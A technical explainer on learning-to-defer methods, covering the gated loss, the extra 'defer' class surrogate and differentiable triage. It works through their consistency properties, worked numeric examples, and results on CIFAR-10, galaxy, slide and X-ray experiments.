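The smaller two-layer networks had 50 hidden units for galaxies and 20 for slides, and the larger ones had 100 and 50. Joint training helped most where the network had the least capacity, as the theory predicts. The simpler design showed the same pattern on the slides, where joint training gained up to 20% with one layer, up to 15% with two layers of 20 units and nothing with 50 units. But on the galaxies, it gained more with two layers (29%) than with one (10–15%). So capacity isn't the only factor, and the paper does not explain the exception.

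Unequal costs also made joint training more useful. When a missed cancer counted double, joint training in the simpler design with 50 hidden units went from a tie with separate training to a gain of up to 10%. Wilder and colleagues attribute this to the need to choose which errors to avoid. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 127 slides and many differences in the value-of-information design were not statistically significant. The researchers also trained several versions of each joint model and reported the best one at each query cost, which may have widened the gaps a little.

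They also tested specialisation more directly by looking at where the errors fell. More than 68% of the panel's errors were in a group containing 10% of the slides. On that group, the separately trained classifier had an error rate of 29%, while the jointly trained one made no errors. The joint classifier did worse on another group, where the pathologists were almost always right. The overall loss fell by 2%. In one class of galaxies, the joint classifier had a higher error rate than the separate one by itself, but a lower error rate together with the volunteers. A small increase in the number of questions could not explain the whole improvement. These results are what specialising should produce, although the group with most of the panel's errors contained only about 13 of the 127 slides.

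### One straight line for two groups

Mozannar and Sontag gave an example in which separate training fails because of the classifier, which can only separate labels with a straight line. The data contain two groups of cases. The expert is always right about the larger group. Part of that group needs a curved boundary, and in another part the labels overlap so much that no classifier could separate them without the expert's extra information. In the smaller group, a straight line can separate the labels almost as well as any rule could.

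A line fitted to everyone reduces the average error over both groups and is unlikely to separate the classes in either group. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the larger group makes up 60% of cases and that this line is wrong on 30% of each group. The deferral rule can still work perfectly by sending the whole larger group to the expert. The classifier then keeps the smaller group, and the system's error is 0.4 × 30% = 12%. If a line fitted to the smaller group alone is wrong on 2% of it, the system's error falls to 0.4 × 2% = 0.8% with the same deferral rule.

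To test this, Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 trials with simulated data. Each trial had two groups with random sizes, positions and spreads, ten measurements per case, and 1,000 cases each for training and testing. The classifier and the deferral rule were linear. The expert used the best boundary for one of the groups. The new method was their own loss, in which α sets how much weight the correct label gets when the expert is right. α = 0 gave the best results. It ignores the label in those cases, so the classifier learns only from cases the expert gets wrong.

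| Method compared with α = 0 | Average advantage of α = 0, in points of system accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 6.39 | 3.71 to 9.06 |
| Gated loss | 2.01 | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| Classifier trained only on the other group, with the groups known | 0.22 | −1.71 to 2.15 |

With α at 0.5 or 1, the system only matched separate training. This is the closest thing to a clean test so far, because the loss still trained the rule and the classifier together and only the weight of the label changed. However, a lower α also makes the system defer more. Joint training did not help while the classifier still had to fit the cases that the expert could handle. The gated loss also did fairly well, beating separate training by about 4.4 points if all the averages come from the same 200 trials.

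### Two kinds of consistency

All these methods minimise a *surrogate loss*, a differentiable loss that stands in for the error count. There are two ways to judge whether a surrogate is a good replacement.

A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system error. Consistency assumes unlimited capacity and unlimited data, so it guarantees little about a linear model. Mozannar and Sontag point out that even in ordinary classification, minimising a convex surrogate can give a linear classifier with arbitrarily high error if the best linear classifier makes any errors.

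*Realizable consistency* concerns the class of functions that an engineer has chosen to search. If some classifier and deferral rule in that class make no errors together, minimising the surrogate loss within the class must find such a pair. Formally, for every tolerance ε there is a δ such that any pair whose surrogate loss is within δ of the lowest in the class has a system error of at most ε. This guarantee does not apply if the class contains no perfect pair.

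The gated loss has realizable consistency but not ordinary consistency. Mozannar and Sontag proved both for a version in which the expert gives only a label, so the expert's loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one:

L = (1 − π) · (−log p) + π · (1 if h ≠ y, otherwise 0)

The proof of realizable consistency starts from a perfect pair and multiplies all its scores by a large number, u. Linear models and most neural networks allow this. The decisions stay the same but become more confident. In a kept case the classifier is right, so p approaches 1 and the classifier's loss approaches 0, while π approaches 0. In a deferred case the expert is right and has no loss. The classifier may be badly wrong, and its log loss can grow in proportion to u, but the weight on that loss, 1 − π, shrinks exponentially. The total loss can therefore get as close to zero as we like.

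An average gated loss near zero also guarantees few errors, because every error adds a minimum amount to the total. If the classifier keeps a case and gets it wrong, the case's weight is at least 0.5 and its log loss at least 0.69, so it adds at least 0.35. A deferred case that the expert gets wrong adds at least 0.5.

Ordinary consistency fails because the two sides have different units. With unlimited functions, the best classifier gives each label its true probability, η_y(x). Its average log loss at x is then the entropy of those probabilities:

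H(x) = − sum over labels of [ η_y(x) · log η_y(x) ]

The gate compares the classifier's entropy with the expert's chance of being wrong, when it should compare the classifier's chance of being wrong. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia with a probability of 0.9, and the radiologist is wrong on 20% of such images. The classifier would be wrong on 10%, so it should keep the X-ray. But the entropy is 0.325, which is above 0.2, so the gate defers and doubles the chance of error. The entropy is never smaller than the classifier's chance of error, so in theory this version of the loss can make the system defer too much but not too little.

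### Why the gate never deferred on CIFAR-10

In practice the opposite happened. For their main image experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which show objects and animals from ten classes. They simulated experts who were always right on the first k classes and guessed at random on the others. The classifier was a 28-layer network that was right on about 90% of the test images by itself. For every k up to 7, the gated loss produced a system that almost never deferred, even when the expert was always right on seven of the ten classes. The system's accuracy was 90.40% each time.

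The network trained for 200 rounds, long enough to fit the training images perfectly, so its training loss fell towards zero. The expert's loss stayed at practically zero for a right answer and at 2.3, the log loss of a uniform guess among ten classes, for a wrong one. The gate's gradient is π(1 − π) times the difference between the classifier's loss and the expert's. If π is 0.5 and the classifier's loss has fallen to 0.001, an image from one of the expert's good classes pulls the gate towards deferring with a strength of 0.00025. In this case, an image from one of the other classes, where the expert's average loss is 2.07, pulls the gate towards keeping with a strength of about 0.52, roughly two thousand times as much.

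The classifier was still wrong on almost a tenth of new images, so deferring would have been useful. But the gate was learning from images that the classifier had memorised, which no longer showed where the classifier was weak. About halfway through training, k = 8 and k = 9 did give good systems, which kept 46% and 40% of the images and were around 94% and 95% accurate, respectively. By the end of training, the gate had stopped deferring in both cases.

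Mozannar and Sontag presented this as evidence that consistency matters. Their explanation fits overfitting better than inconsistency, since the inconsistency they proved would make a gate defer too often. They also suggested training the classifier and the gate on different data, which would address the memorising. The gate can also go to the other extreme and defer every case. In the 2023 benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, the gated loss scored 55.0% with k = 5, which is what this expert would score by answering everything.

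### "Defer" as an extra class

The replacement that Mozannar and Sontag proposed treats deferring as one more label. A network for ten classes gets eleven outputs, and the usual softmax function turns the eleven scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. Let f_y be the fraction for the correct label and f_D the fraction for deferring. The system defers if f_D is at least as large as the fraction of every ordinary label. The loss is

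L = −log f_y − (1 if h = y, otherwise 0) · log f_D

If the expert is wrong, this is ordinary log loss with an extra class, "defer", that is never correct. If the expert is right, both the label and "defer" count as correct. The loss is convex in the scores, so a linear model has no poor local minima. A deep network has no such guarantee, because its scores are not linear in its parameters. The loss is a special case of one for choosing among actions with different penalties, which weights each action's log term by the largest penalty minus that action's own penalty. The penalty for deferring can include a charge for the expert's time.

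To find the minimum for unlimited functions, fix an input x and write a for the expert's probability of being right on it. The average loss is

− sum over labels of [ η_y · log f_y ] − a · log f_D

The η_y add up to 1, so the weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + a. The derivative with respect to any one score is the total weight times that score's fraction, minus its own weight. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

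f_y = η_y / (1 + a)  and  f_D = a / (1 + a)

All the fractions have the same denominator, so f_D exceeds the largest f_y exactly when a exceeds the largest η_y. This is the ideal division of cases, and the loss is consistent. For an X-ray whose labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a radiologist who is right 60% of the time, the fractions are 0.44 and 0.19 for the labels and 0.38 for deferral, so the classifier keeps the X-ray. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a radiologist who is right 98% of the time, they are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, so the X-ray goes to the radiologist.

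Because of the shared denominator, recovering the expert's probability of being right means computing f_D / (1 − f_D). This ratio is above 1 whenever f_D is above 0.5, and nothing in a real network prevents that. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces these impossible probabilities to the loss normalising the labels and the expert together.

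The first term, −log f_y, is the bigger problem for specialising because it has full weight whether or not the expert is right. When the expert is right, the gradient on the label's score is 2f_y − 1, so training keeps raising that score until f_y reaches one half. If the system defers such a case with f_D = 0.98 and f_y = 0.01, the system error is zero but the loss is 4.6. Splitting the fractions equally between the label and "defer" would reduce the loss to 1.4. The gradient on the label's score is −0.98, almost as strong as the −0.99 it would be if the expert were wrong. The gated loss with π = 0.98 would give the classifier a weight of only 0.02 on this case.

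A straight line can't satisfy both demands, though a large network can. In the example with two groups, the first term makes the line fit the larger group even after the system has learned to defer it. That explains why the consistent version, with α = 1, did no better than separate training in the 200 trials. It also means the loss lacks realizable consistency, as Mozannar and colleagues later proved. In 2023 they still listed finding a loss with both kinds of consistency as an open problem. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* reports a solution.

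The setting α multiplies the first term in the cases where the expert is right. With α = 0, the weights add up to 1 and the minimum is

f_y = P(the label is y and the expert is wrong)  and  f_D = a

This version lets the classifier ignore the cases the expert gets right, but it is no longer consistent. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia with probability 0.9 and the radiologist is right 60% of the time whatever the label is. Then f_y for pneumonia is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and f_D is 0.6, so the system defers and raises the error from 10% to 40%. Requiring consistency would therefore have excluded the version that did best in the 200 trials. That version works well when the expert's strengths and weaknesses fall into separate groups, as they did in those trials.

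### Results with larger networks

On CIFAR-10, the new loss beat both older methods for most experts. The expert's own accuracy in this table follows from how the simulation works. The other columns give the accuracy of the whole system.

| Classes the expert knows (k) | Expert alone | Gated loss | Separate training | Extra class, α = 1 | Extra class, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 90.40% | 90.47% | 90.41% | 90.92% |
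| 3 | 37% | 90.40% | 90.71% | 91.47% | 91.94% |
| 5 | 55% | 90.40% | 92.52% | 93.40% | 93.66% |
| 7 | 73% | 90.40% | 95.50% | 96.49% | 97.11% |
| 9 | 91% | 95.09% | 98.05% | 97.70% | 99.00% |

The advantage over separate training was about one point, far less than in the trials with straight lines. At k = 9, the consistent version was slightly worse than separate training. With α = 0.5, the loss did better in every row, although that setting breaks consistency.

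The difference was larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, the system with the extra class was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag point out that separate training has to fit two networks to the same few images, while their method needs only one. The system with the extra class also kept fewer images. It kept 36% and was right on 72% of those, while separate training kept 73% and was right on 59%. Much of the gain could therefore come from keeping fewer and easier images. With all 50,000 training images, both methods kept about 71–72%, and the system with the extra class was right on 95.4% of the images it kept, compared with 92.5% for separate training. Even this does not prove that its classifier had specialised, because the two systems may have kept different images.

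Mozannar and Sontag also derived an upper limit on how far a jointly chosen classifier and deferral rule can fall short of the best pair in their class when training directly minimises the error count. The limit grows with the capacity of the classifier and of the deferral rule. One of its terms is calculated as if the training set had only half as many cases as the expert gets wrong, which is 50 cases if the expert is wrong on 10% of 1,000. They took this as a sign that learning to defer needs more data than learning to reject, though an upper limit cannot prove it.

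In another test, classifying offensive tweets, the new loss and separate training were within half a point of each other for all three simulated experts. On chest X-rays, the simulated expert was always right if the image showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. The new method did better than separate training on all five conditions, with its best AU-ROC higher by 0.016 to 0.043. AU-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. However, the network had trained for three rounds on ordinary log loss and only one on the new loss, so it had little time to specialise.

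The only test with real people's answers used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty volunteers' labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers drew one volunteer's answer at random for each image and used half the images for training. They then trained a model to predict where volunteers go wrong and used it to fill in the missing answers for the other 50,000 images. The volunteers alone were right 95.2% of the time. Adding a separately trained classifier didn't improve on that (95.1%), while training with the new loss raised accuracy to 96.3%. The classifier trained with the new loss kept 52% of the images, compared with 79% for separate training, so the more accurate system needed more than twice as many human answers.

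## 2021: each case goes to whoever has the lower loss

The methods of 2018 and 2020 train the deferral rule and the classifier together by gradient descent. Okati and colleagues instead worked out the best possible rule for any given classifier, which is a comparison of two losses, and trained the classifier only on the cases that the rule leaves to it. They call this method *differentiable triage*.

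Members of the same group had started with simpler models. Gomez Rodriguez's lecture on this research, *Learning under algorithmic triage*, begins with ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalising large coefficients. Once someone has chosen which training cases go to the expert, a formula gives the best function for the rest, so the only remaining problem is choosing which cases to defer. That choice is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. A greedy method defers whichever case helps most, one at a time, and reaches a certain share of the best achievable value. The group found a similar method for support vector machines, which are simple classifiers, but neither method extends easily to deep networks. Differentiable triage works with any model that gradient descent can train, though its guarantees are weak.

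### The best rule for a fixed classifier

The task is to find the classifier m and the rule r with the lowest system loss, L(m, r), among all pairs that send at most a fraction b of the cases to the expert. Suppose first that someone has already chosen m. For an input x, let d(x) be the amount by which deferring lowers the loss on average:

d(x) = expected loss of m on x − expected loss of the expert on x

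These are expected losses because two patients with the same X-ray can have different diagnoses, and two radiologists can read the same X-ray differently. The system loss is then

L(m, r) = average of ℓ(m(x), y) − average of r(x) · d(x)

The rule has no influence on the first term. To make the second as large as possible, the rule should defer the cases with the largest d(x), and stop when it reaches the cap or runs out of cases with a positive d(x). Theorem 3 of Okati and colleagues puts this as a threshold:

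r\*(x) = 1 if d(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the number τ ≥ 0 that minimises

τ · b + average of max(d(x) − τ, 0)

As τ rises, the first part grows at the rate b, and the second shrinks at a rate equal to the fraction of cases with d(x) above τ. The two rates are equal when the rule defers exactly a fraction b of cases. If the expert is better on fewer cases than the cap allows, the minimum is at τ = 0 and the cap has no effect. A case goes to the expert only if that lowers the loss by more than the threshold t.

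For the four X-rays from the beginning, d is −0.4 for A, 0.7 for B, −0.2 for C and 0.9 for D. With b = 0.25, every τ between 0.7 and 0.9 gives the minimum, 0.225. A threshold of 0.8, for example, defers only D. Deferring D lowers the system loss by the same amount, from 0.65 to 0.425.

Mozannar and Sontag's ideal division is a special case of this rule, with errors as the loss, no cap and the best possible classifier. Theorem 3 holds for any classifier and any loss. Raghu and colleagues had already ranked eye photographs by an estimate of the same difference. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the rule for a chain of two models, where the first passes an input on if the second is more likely to be right by a margin larger than the cost of running it. The threshold there is a known cost, whereas under a cap it depends on the data. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*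 (2026), the experts have a queue of limited length, and the threshold changes with the time and the number of cases waiting. When the queue is full, the system has to keep every case.

Disagreement among experts also affects d(x), because an expert's expected loss then differs from the loss of the experts' average answer. Suppose the correct severity grade is 3, half of the doctors say 2 and the other half say 4. Their average answer has a squared loss of 0, but whichever doctor receives the case has a squared loss of 1. Okati and colleagues proved that using the average answer in the formula underestimates the system loss wherever doctors disagree. If the training data contain several answers for a case, their method averages the losses, not the answers.

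### Ties at the threshold

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, found an exception to the theorem. Suppose the expert is always right and the input carries no information about the label, so the classifier is wrong half the time on every input. Then d(x) = 0.5 everywhere, and the formula gives t = 0.5 for any cap below 1. No d(x) exceeds t, so the rule never defers and the system is wrong on 50% of cases. With a cap of 40%, sending any 40% of cases to the expert would lower the error rate to 30%.

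The remedy is to defer some of the tied cases at random. Randomness also helps when many inputs are identical, because a deterministic rule must treat them all alike. In an invented example, the cap is 50% and the expert is better on three groups of identical inputs. The first group makes up 30% of cases and has d = 0.5. The second and third make up 25% each and have d = 0.4. After deferring the first group, adding either of the others would break the cap, so the system loss falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Deferring the second and third groups instead would lower it by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Choosing the best combination of whole groups is a form of the knapsack problem, and Charusaie and Samadi proved that it is NP-hard. A randomized rule can defer the whole first group and enough randomly chosen cases from the other two to reach the cap, which lowers the loss by 0.23 and requires no search.

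Two X-rays are practically never identical, so ties matter little for images. Ties matter more for records with only a few fields, such as those in COMPAS.

### When the ordinary classifier is suboptimal

The theorem takes the classifier as given. Whether a hospital should train a different classifier for use with a radiologist depends on the gradients, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model learns a single number, predicts it for every case, and has squared error as its loss. Half of the cases have the label 0 and an expert loss of 0.04. The other half have the label 1 and an expert loss of 0.01.

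When trained on all cases, the model predicts 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25 on each. Deferring lowers the loss by 0.21 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, so with b = 0.5 the rule defers the second group. The system loss is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.13.

The gradient of the squared loss is 2(m − y). At m = 0.5, it is +1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so the two cancel out and ordinary training stops there. But the expert now answers the second group, so that group's gradient no longer counts. The first group's gradient pushes the prediction down to 0, where the model makes no errors on the cases it keeps and the system loss is 0.005.

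Proposition 4 of Okati and colleagues gives the general result. It concerns a classifier that minimises the average loss over all cases, paired with the best deferral rule for that classifier. If the classifier's average gradient over the deferred cases is not zero, another classifier in the same class gives a lower system loss. The gradients over all cases sum to zero, so if the sum over the deferred cases is not zero, the sum over the kept cases isn't either. A small step against the gradient over the kept cases therefore lowers the loss on those cases, and the classifier's loss on the deferred cases doesn't count towards the system loss. Proposition 5 extends this to classifiers trained in any other way, which are suboptimal whenever their average gradient over the kept cases is not zero.

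For a classifier of unlimited capacity, the condition never holds, because the classifier's average gradient is zero at each input and therefore in any group of inputs. A deferral cap does not change this. Charusaie and Samadi show that the ideal ordinary classifier is still a best choice under a cap, because the cap restricts only the deferral rule. A fairness requirement on the whole system, however, can change the ideal classifier. The condition is also nearly useless for a network that has memorised its training data, because the network's gradients are close to zero on every training case.

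In slides for a conference talk, Okati and colleagues made a stronger claim, that there is a gain whenever the ordinary classifier fails to predict the deferred cases perfectly. This is too strong. If 70% of the patients whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia, a classifier that gives each of them a 0.7 probability of pneumonia does not predict their outcomes perfectly, but no other prediction from the image would have a lower average log loss.

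The ordinary classifier may not be the best partner even when the gradients of the deferred cases average zero. In the one-number example with b = 1, the expert is better on both groups, so the rule defers everything. The gradients of the deferred cases are +1 and −1, which average zero, so the proposition does not apply. The system loss is 0.025, but the model that predicts 0 would lower it to 0.005.

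### The training loop

Okati and colleagues alternate between training the classifier and reassigning the cases:

1. Train the classifier on all cases.
2. For each of the n training cases, subtract the expert's loss from the classifier's loss, and sort the cases from the lowest difference to the highest.
3. Keep the first max((1 − b)n, p) cases, where p is the number of cases on which the classifier has the lower loss.
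4. Starting from the current parameters, take gradient steps on the kept cases only.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

With ten cases and b = 0.4, the classifier must keep at least six. If it has the lower loss on eight, it keeps all eight and the expert gets two. If it has the lower loss on only three, it keeps those three and also the three where its loss exceeds the expert's by the least. So under a tight cap, the classifier also trains on cases the expert would handle better.

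This loop needs no gate because the labels and the expert's answers are available for the training cases. It doesn't have to compute the threshold either, because taking a fixed number of cases from a sorted list has the same effect and settles ties. Charusaie and Samadi proved that for a fixed classifier such a ranking gives the best yes-or-no assignment of the training cases, and that a randomized assignment could lower the average loss by at most 1/n more. The theorem compares expected losses, but the loop compares observed ones. This difference matters in the cases where Mozannar and colleagues later showed the method failing.

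The paper's text and pseudocode differ in two ways. In the text, the classifier from the previous round ranks the whole training set, and the assignment stays fixed for a round of gradient steps. In the pseudocode, the current classifier ranks the cases again within every mini-batch, the small group of cases used for a single gradient step. The only extra computation is sorting each batch, but the cap then applies to each batch separately. If b = 0.2 and the expert is much better on five cases in a batch of ten, the classifier still has to train on eight of the ten. The pseudocode also starts by ranking with an untrained classifier, whereas the version in the text starts by deferring nothing.

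The deferral decision is still a yes-or-no choice, and no gradient passes through the sorting. The method is differentiable in the sense that the assignment stays fixed during each gradient step, so that the loss to be minimised is an ordinary average over the kept cases:

gradient = (1/n) · sum over kept cases of ∂ℓ(m(x), y)/∂θ

Holding the assignment fixed still gives the full gradient at the parameter values used to compute the ranking, unless cases tie exactly at the threshold. Changing the classifier also changes the best assignment, but if a case changes sides after a tiny step, the two choices were almost equally good, so the change has almost no effect on the loss. As the parameters move further from those values, the assignment gradually goes out of date, until the next ranking replaces it.

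Each case has a weight of 0 or 1 in the classifier's training, instead of the 1 − π used with the 2018 gate. A ranking can return a case to the classifier in a single round, while a gate that almost always defers is slow to change. But the classifier does not train on cases assigned to the expert, so a case returns only if training on other cases lowers the classifier's loss on it, or if the classifier must keep more cases to respect the cap.

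### A looser cap can give a worse result

The one-number model shows how the cap affects the loop. The first column of losses is for the ordinary model, which always predicts 0.5, used with its best deferral rule. The second is for the model and rule reached by running the loop from there until nothing changes.

| Deferral cap, b | Ordinary model, best rule | After the loop | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
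| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.078 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.50 |

With b = 0.25, the model has to keep the whole first group and half of the second, so it predicts one third, a compromise between the two groups, and specialising gains little. With b = 0.5, it keeps only the first group, learns to predict 0 and reaches the lowest system loss possible for any pair here. The expert alone would have a loss of 0.025, so this pair shows complementarity.

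With b = 0.75, the model at first keeps only half of the first group. That is enough for it to learn 0. It then has a lower loss than the expert on the entire first group, so it keeps all of it. The expert ends up with half of the cases, although the cap allows three quarters.

With b = 1, the loop never changes the model. The ordinary model has a higher loss than the expert on every case, so p = 0, and (1 − b)n is also 0. The model keeps no cases, so its gradient is zero and the system loss stays at 0.025. The best pair from the previous rows is still allowed, because a cap of 1 permits deferring everything but does not require it. The loop does not reach that pair because it assigns cases using the model's current losses, which do not reflect what the model could learn if it kept some cases. Running the loop with b = 0.5 first and then raising the cap to 1 would avoid the problem, since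 by then the model would have the lower loss on the first group.

The starting point matters under other caps as well. With b = 0.5, a model that starts with a prediction of 0.51 ends at 0, and the system loss is 0.005. A model that starts at 0.52 trails the expert by slightly less on the second group than on the first, so it keeps the second group and ends at 1. The expert then answers the first group, where its loss is 0.04, and the system loss is 0.02. Further training can't undo this choice, because each round makes the model better on the group it has and worse on the other. The version of the algorithm in the text gets the better result here because it starts from ordinary training, and therefore from 0.5, while the version in the pseudocode may start anywhere.

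### What the convergence results guarantee

Okati and colleagues give two guarantees for the loop. One of them, Proposition 6, gives a minimum improvement from one round to the next. It assumes that the curvature of the loss (how quickly its gradient can change) is at most Λ and that the learning rate, α, is below 1/Λ. With the assignment fixed, each gradient step then lowers the system loss by at least α/2 times the squared length of the gradient. Ranking the cases again cannot raise the loss, because the new assignment is the best one for the new classifier.

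In the one-number example with b = 0.5, the gradient at a prediction of 0.5 is 0.5 (the first group's gradient of 1, multiplied by its share of the cases). One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.4 lowers the prediction to 0.3 and the system loss from 0.13 to 0.05. The loss falls by 0.08, which is more than the guaranteed reduction of 0.05.

The loss strictly falls in a round only if the gradient over the kept cases is not zero, a condition missing from the proposition as printed. With b = 1, that gradient is zero from the beginning, so the loss never changes. Okati and colleagues also write that the procedure converges to a local minimum of the training loss. The point where the model gets stuck is a local minimum only in a weak sense, because the system loss is 0.025 for every prediction between 0.2 and 0.9. The proof also uses the exact gradient over all cases, whereas a mini-batch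 gives a noisy estimate, and a single step based on it can raise the loss.

The second guarantee, Theorem 7, compares the final result with the best possible pair. It makes stronger assumptions. The loss must be convex in the classifier's parameters, with a curvature between Λmin and Λmax, where Λmin is above zero. Its slope must be at most H, and each round must train the classifier all the way to the minimum for the current assignment. In the limit of many rounds, the gap between the system loss and the best achievable one is then at most

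4H²Λmax / (Λmin²(1 − b)²)

Gomez Rodriguez's lecture lists this as a global guarantee, but the bound does not shrink with more rounds or more data. If the constants are all 1, the bound is 16 at b = 0.5 and 400 at b = 0.9, and it grows without limit as b approaches 1. The one-number model meets the assumptions if its prediction is restricted to between 0 and 1. Its loss then has curvature 2 and slope at most 2, so the bound is 32 at b = 0.5, although the loss itself never exceeds 1.

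The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first is proportional to the improvement made in the latest round, and it disappears as the loop settles. The second depends on the distance between the current parameters and the best ones. The bound stays so large because the proof replaces this distance with a fixed limit, 2H/(Λmin(1 − b)), which follows from the assumptions alone and does not depend on training. A loss that curves upwards everywhere gets steeper further from its minimum, so its slope can stay below H only if all the allowed parameters lie close together.

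The same limit gives a better bound without any algorithm. Moving a distance D changes the loss by at most H · D, so every classifier in the class, trained or not, is within

2H² / (Λmin(1 − b))

of the best system loss when paired with its own best rule. With all constants equal to 1 and b = 0.5, this is 4, compared with 16 for the theorem. The theorem's bound is larger by a factor of 2Λmax/(Λmin(1 − b)), which is never below 2. It is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer the trained classifier over one with arbitrary parameters.

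The squared loss of the one-number model is convex, with a single best prediction for any fixed set of kept cases. But when the kept cases can change, the system loss has separate low points at 0 and 1, and the loop can end at either despite the convexity.

### A second network for new cases

This assignment depends on the label and the radiologist's answer, which are unknown for new patients. After the last round, Okati and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the final assignment. Its input is x, and its target is 1 if the case went to the expert and 0 if it stayed with the classifier. The researchers choose a cut-off on held-out data, and the system defers when the network's output probability is at or above it. The guarantees above concern the exact assignment on the training cases, so they do not cover the second network's imitation of it.

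Charusaie and Samadi object that such targets omit information the rule needs. Their argument, which treats each answer as either right or wrong, can be illustrated with two hospitals. In the first, the radiologist is always right and the classifier is right on two thirds of the X-rays. In the second, the classifier is right on two thirds and the radiologist only on the remaining third. Nothing in the images indicates who will be right. If the target is "defer" only when the radiologist is right and the classifier is wrong, a random third of the X-rays in each hospital has that target.

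A network trained on these targets therefore learns the same rule at both hospitals. The first hospital should defer every X-ray and make no errors, while the second should keep every X-ray and be wrong on a third. If the network keeps everything, the first hospital is wrong on a third of its X-rays. If it defers everything, the second is wrong on two thirds. (The paper gives two thirds for both error rates, but the argument does not depend on this difference.) Charusaie and Samadi proved that a similar pair of examples exists for every fixed way of choosing a single "defer" or "keep" target based on whether the expert is right and whether the classifier is right.

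Differentiable triage compares log losses, which are finer than right or wrong, but its targets still omit the size of the difference. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that, for chains of models, the harm from a wrong deferral decision is proportional to the difference between the two error probabilities. The imitation network, by contrast, is trained with equal weight on every target. Suppose ten X-rays look alike. The radiologist's loss is lower by 1.0 on four of them and higher by 0.1 on the other six. Her loss is lower by 0.34 on average, so all ten should go to her. But only 40% of the targets are "defer", so the network outputs 0.4, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier keeps all ten.

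A cut-off of 0.3 would correctly send this group to the radiologist. But another group might have the same share of "defer" targets and the opposite amounts, with the radiologist better by 0.1 on four X-rays and worse by 1.0 on six. The network outputs 0.4 for both groups, so no single cut-off can send the first to the radiologist and leave the second with the classifier.

One way to avoid this is to predict the size of the difference, d(x). Another is to estimate each party's chance of being right and compare the two, as Charusaie and Samadi do. Okati and colleagues found that imitation worked well enough in their experiments. They suggested that level-set estimation, which uses noisy observations to find the region where an unknown function exceeds a given value, might provide rules with known error bounds, but left this for future work.

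## 2021: what the specialised classifier gained and gave up

Okati and colleagues tested differentiable triage on one artificial problem and two datasets of human answers, one about tweets and the other about galaxies. The artificial problem is small enough to check by hand, and it separates the benefit of a good deferral rule from that of a specialised classifier.

### One curve for two shapes

The task is to predict a number y from a number x between −3 and 3. The correct y lies on an S-shaped curve, S_θ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), whose steepness θ varies by region. The expert gives the correct y plus random noise, and the amount of noise also varies by region.

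| Region of x | Steepness of the true curve, θ | Expert's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.5 | 1 | 0.008 |
| −1.5 to 0 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 5 | 0.002 |

The classifier (strictly a regression model, since it predicts a number) has a single parameter, θ, for the whole range, so it can match the gentle curve, the steep one or something in between. Okati and colleagues drew 72 points and measured the system loss, here the average squared error, for four combinations of classifier and rule. They trained the specialised classifier using their training loop with a deferral cap of 1.

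| Classifier | Deferral rule | System loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None, the classifier answers everything | 0.0053 |
| Ordinary | Best rule for the ordinary classifier | 0.0020 |
| Specialised | Best rule for the ordinary classifier | 0.0031 |
| Specialised | Best rule for the specialised classifier | 0.0009 |

The expert alone would have a loss of about 0.0038, the average over the four regions. The ordinary classifier and its best rule therefore show complementarity without any specialising. Adding the rule lowers the loss by 0.0033 and specialising lowers it by another 0.0011, so three quarters of the total improvement comes from the rule, although specialising cuts the remaining loss by more than half.

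The numbers fit a classifier that learned the gentle curve, which covers the two regions where the expert is least reliable. With θ = 1, the classifier would make no errors there, and the expert's errors in the other two regions would give a system loss of 0.00075, close to the reported 0.0009. If it had learned the steep curve instead, the expert would have had to answer in the two noisy regions, and the system loss would have been about 0.003.

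It gives up a lot in exchange. Over a very large sample, a classifier with θ = 1 that had to answer every case would have a loss of about 0.018, compared with about 0.010 for the best compromise. (The second number is nearly twice the published 0.0053, so the exact values from the 72 points should not be taken too seriously.)

This problem suits specialising unusually well because no single curve can fit all the data, and the expert is good in exactly the regions that share a curve. The four losses are training losses, and the rules come from comparing losses directly, with no second network to predict the assignment. These losses measure how much specialising can gain when the rule is perfect.

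### A specialised classifier with the wrong rule

The loss of 0.0031 comes from pairing the specialised classifier with a rule meant for the ordinary one. It is 55% higher than the ordinary classifier's loss under the same rule, and more than three times the specialised classifier's loss under its own rule. Okati and colleagues show the other three results in the slides for their talk, but not this one.

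Two points on the curve explain the increase. Suppose the ordinary classifier learns θ = 2. At x = 2 the correct answer is almost exactly 1 and the ordinary classifier predicts 0.98, a squared error of 0.0003. The expert's average error there is 0.002, so the rule keeps the case. But the specialised classifier predicts 0.88, an error of 0.014, which is seven times the expert's. At x = 1 the ordinary classifier is far off, so its rule sends the case to the expert, although the specialised classifier would have answered it perfectly.

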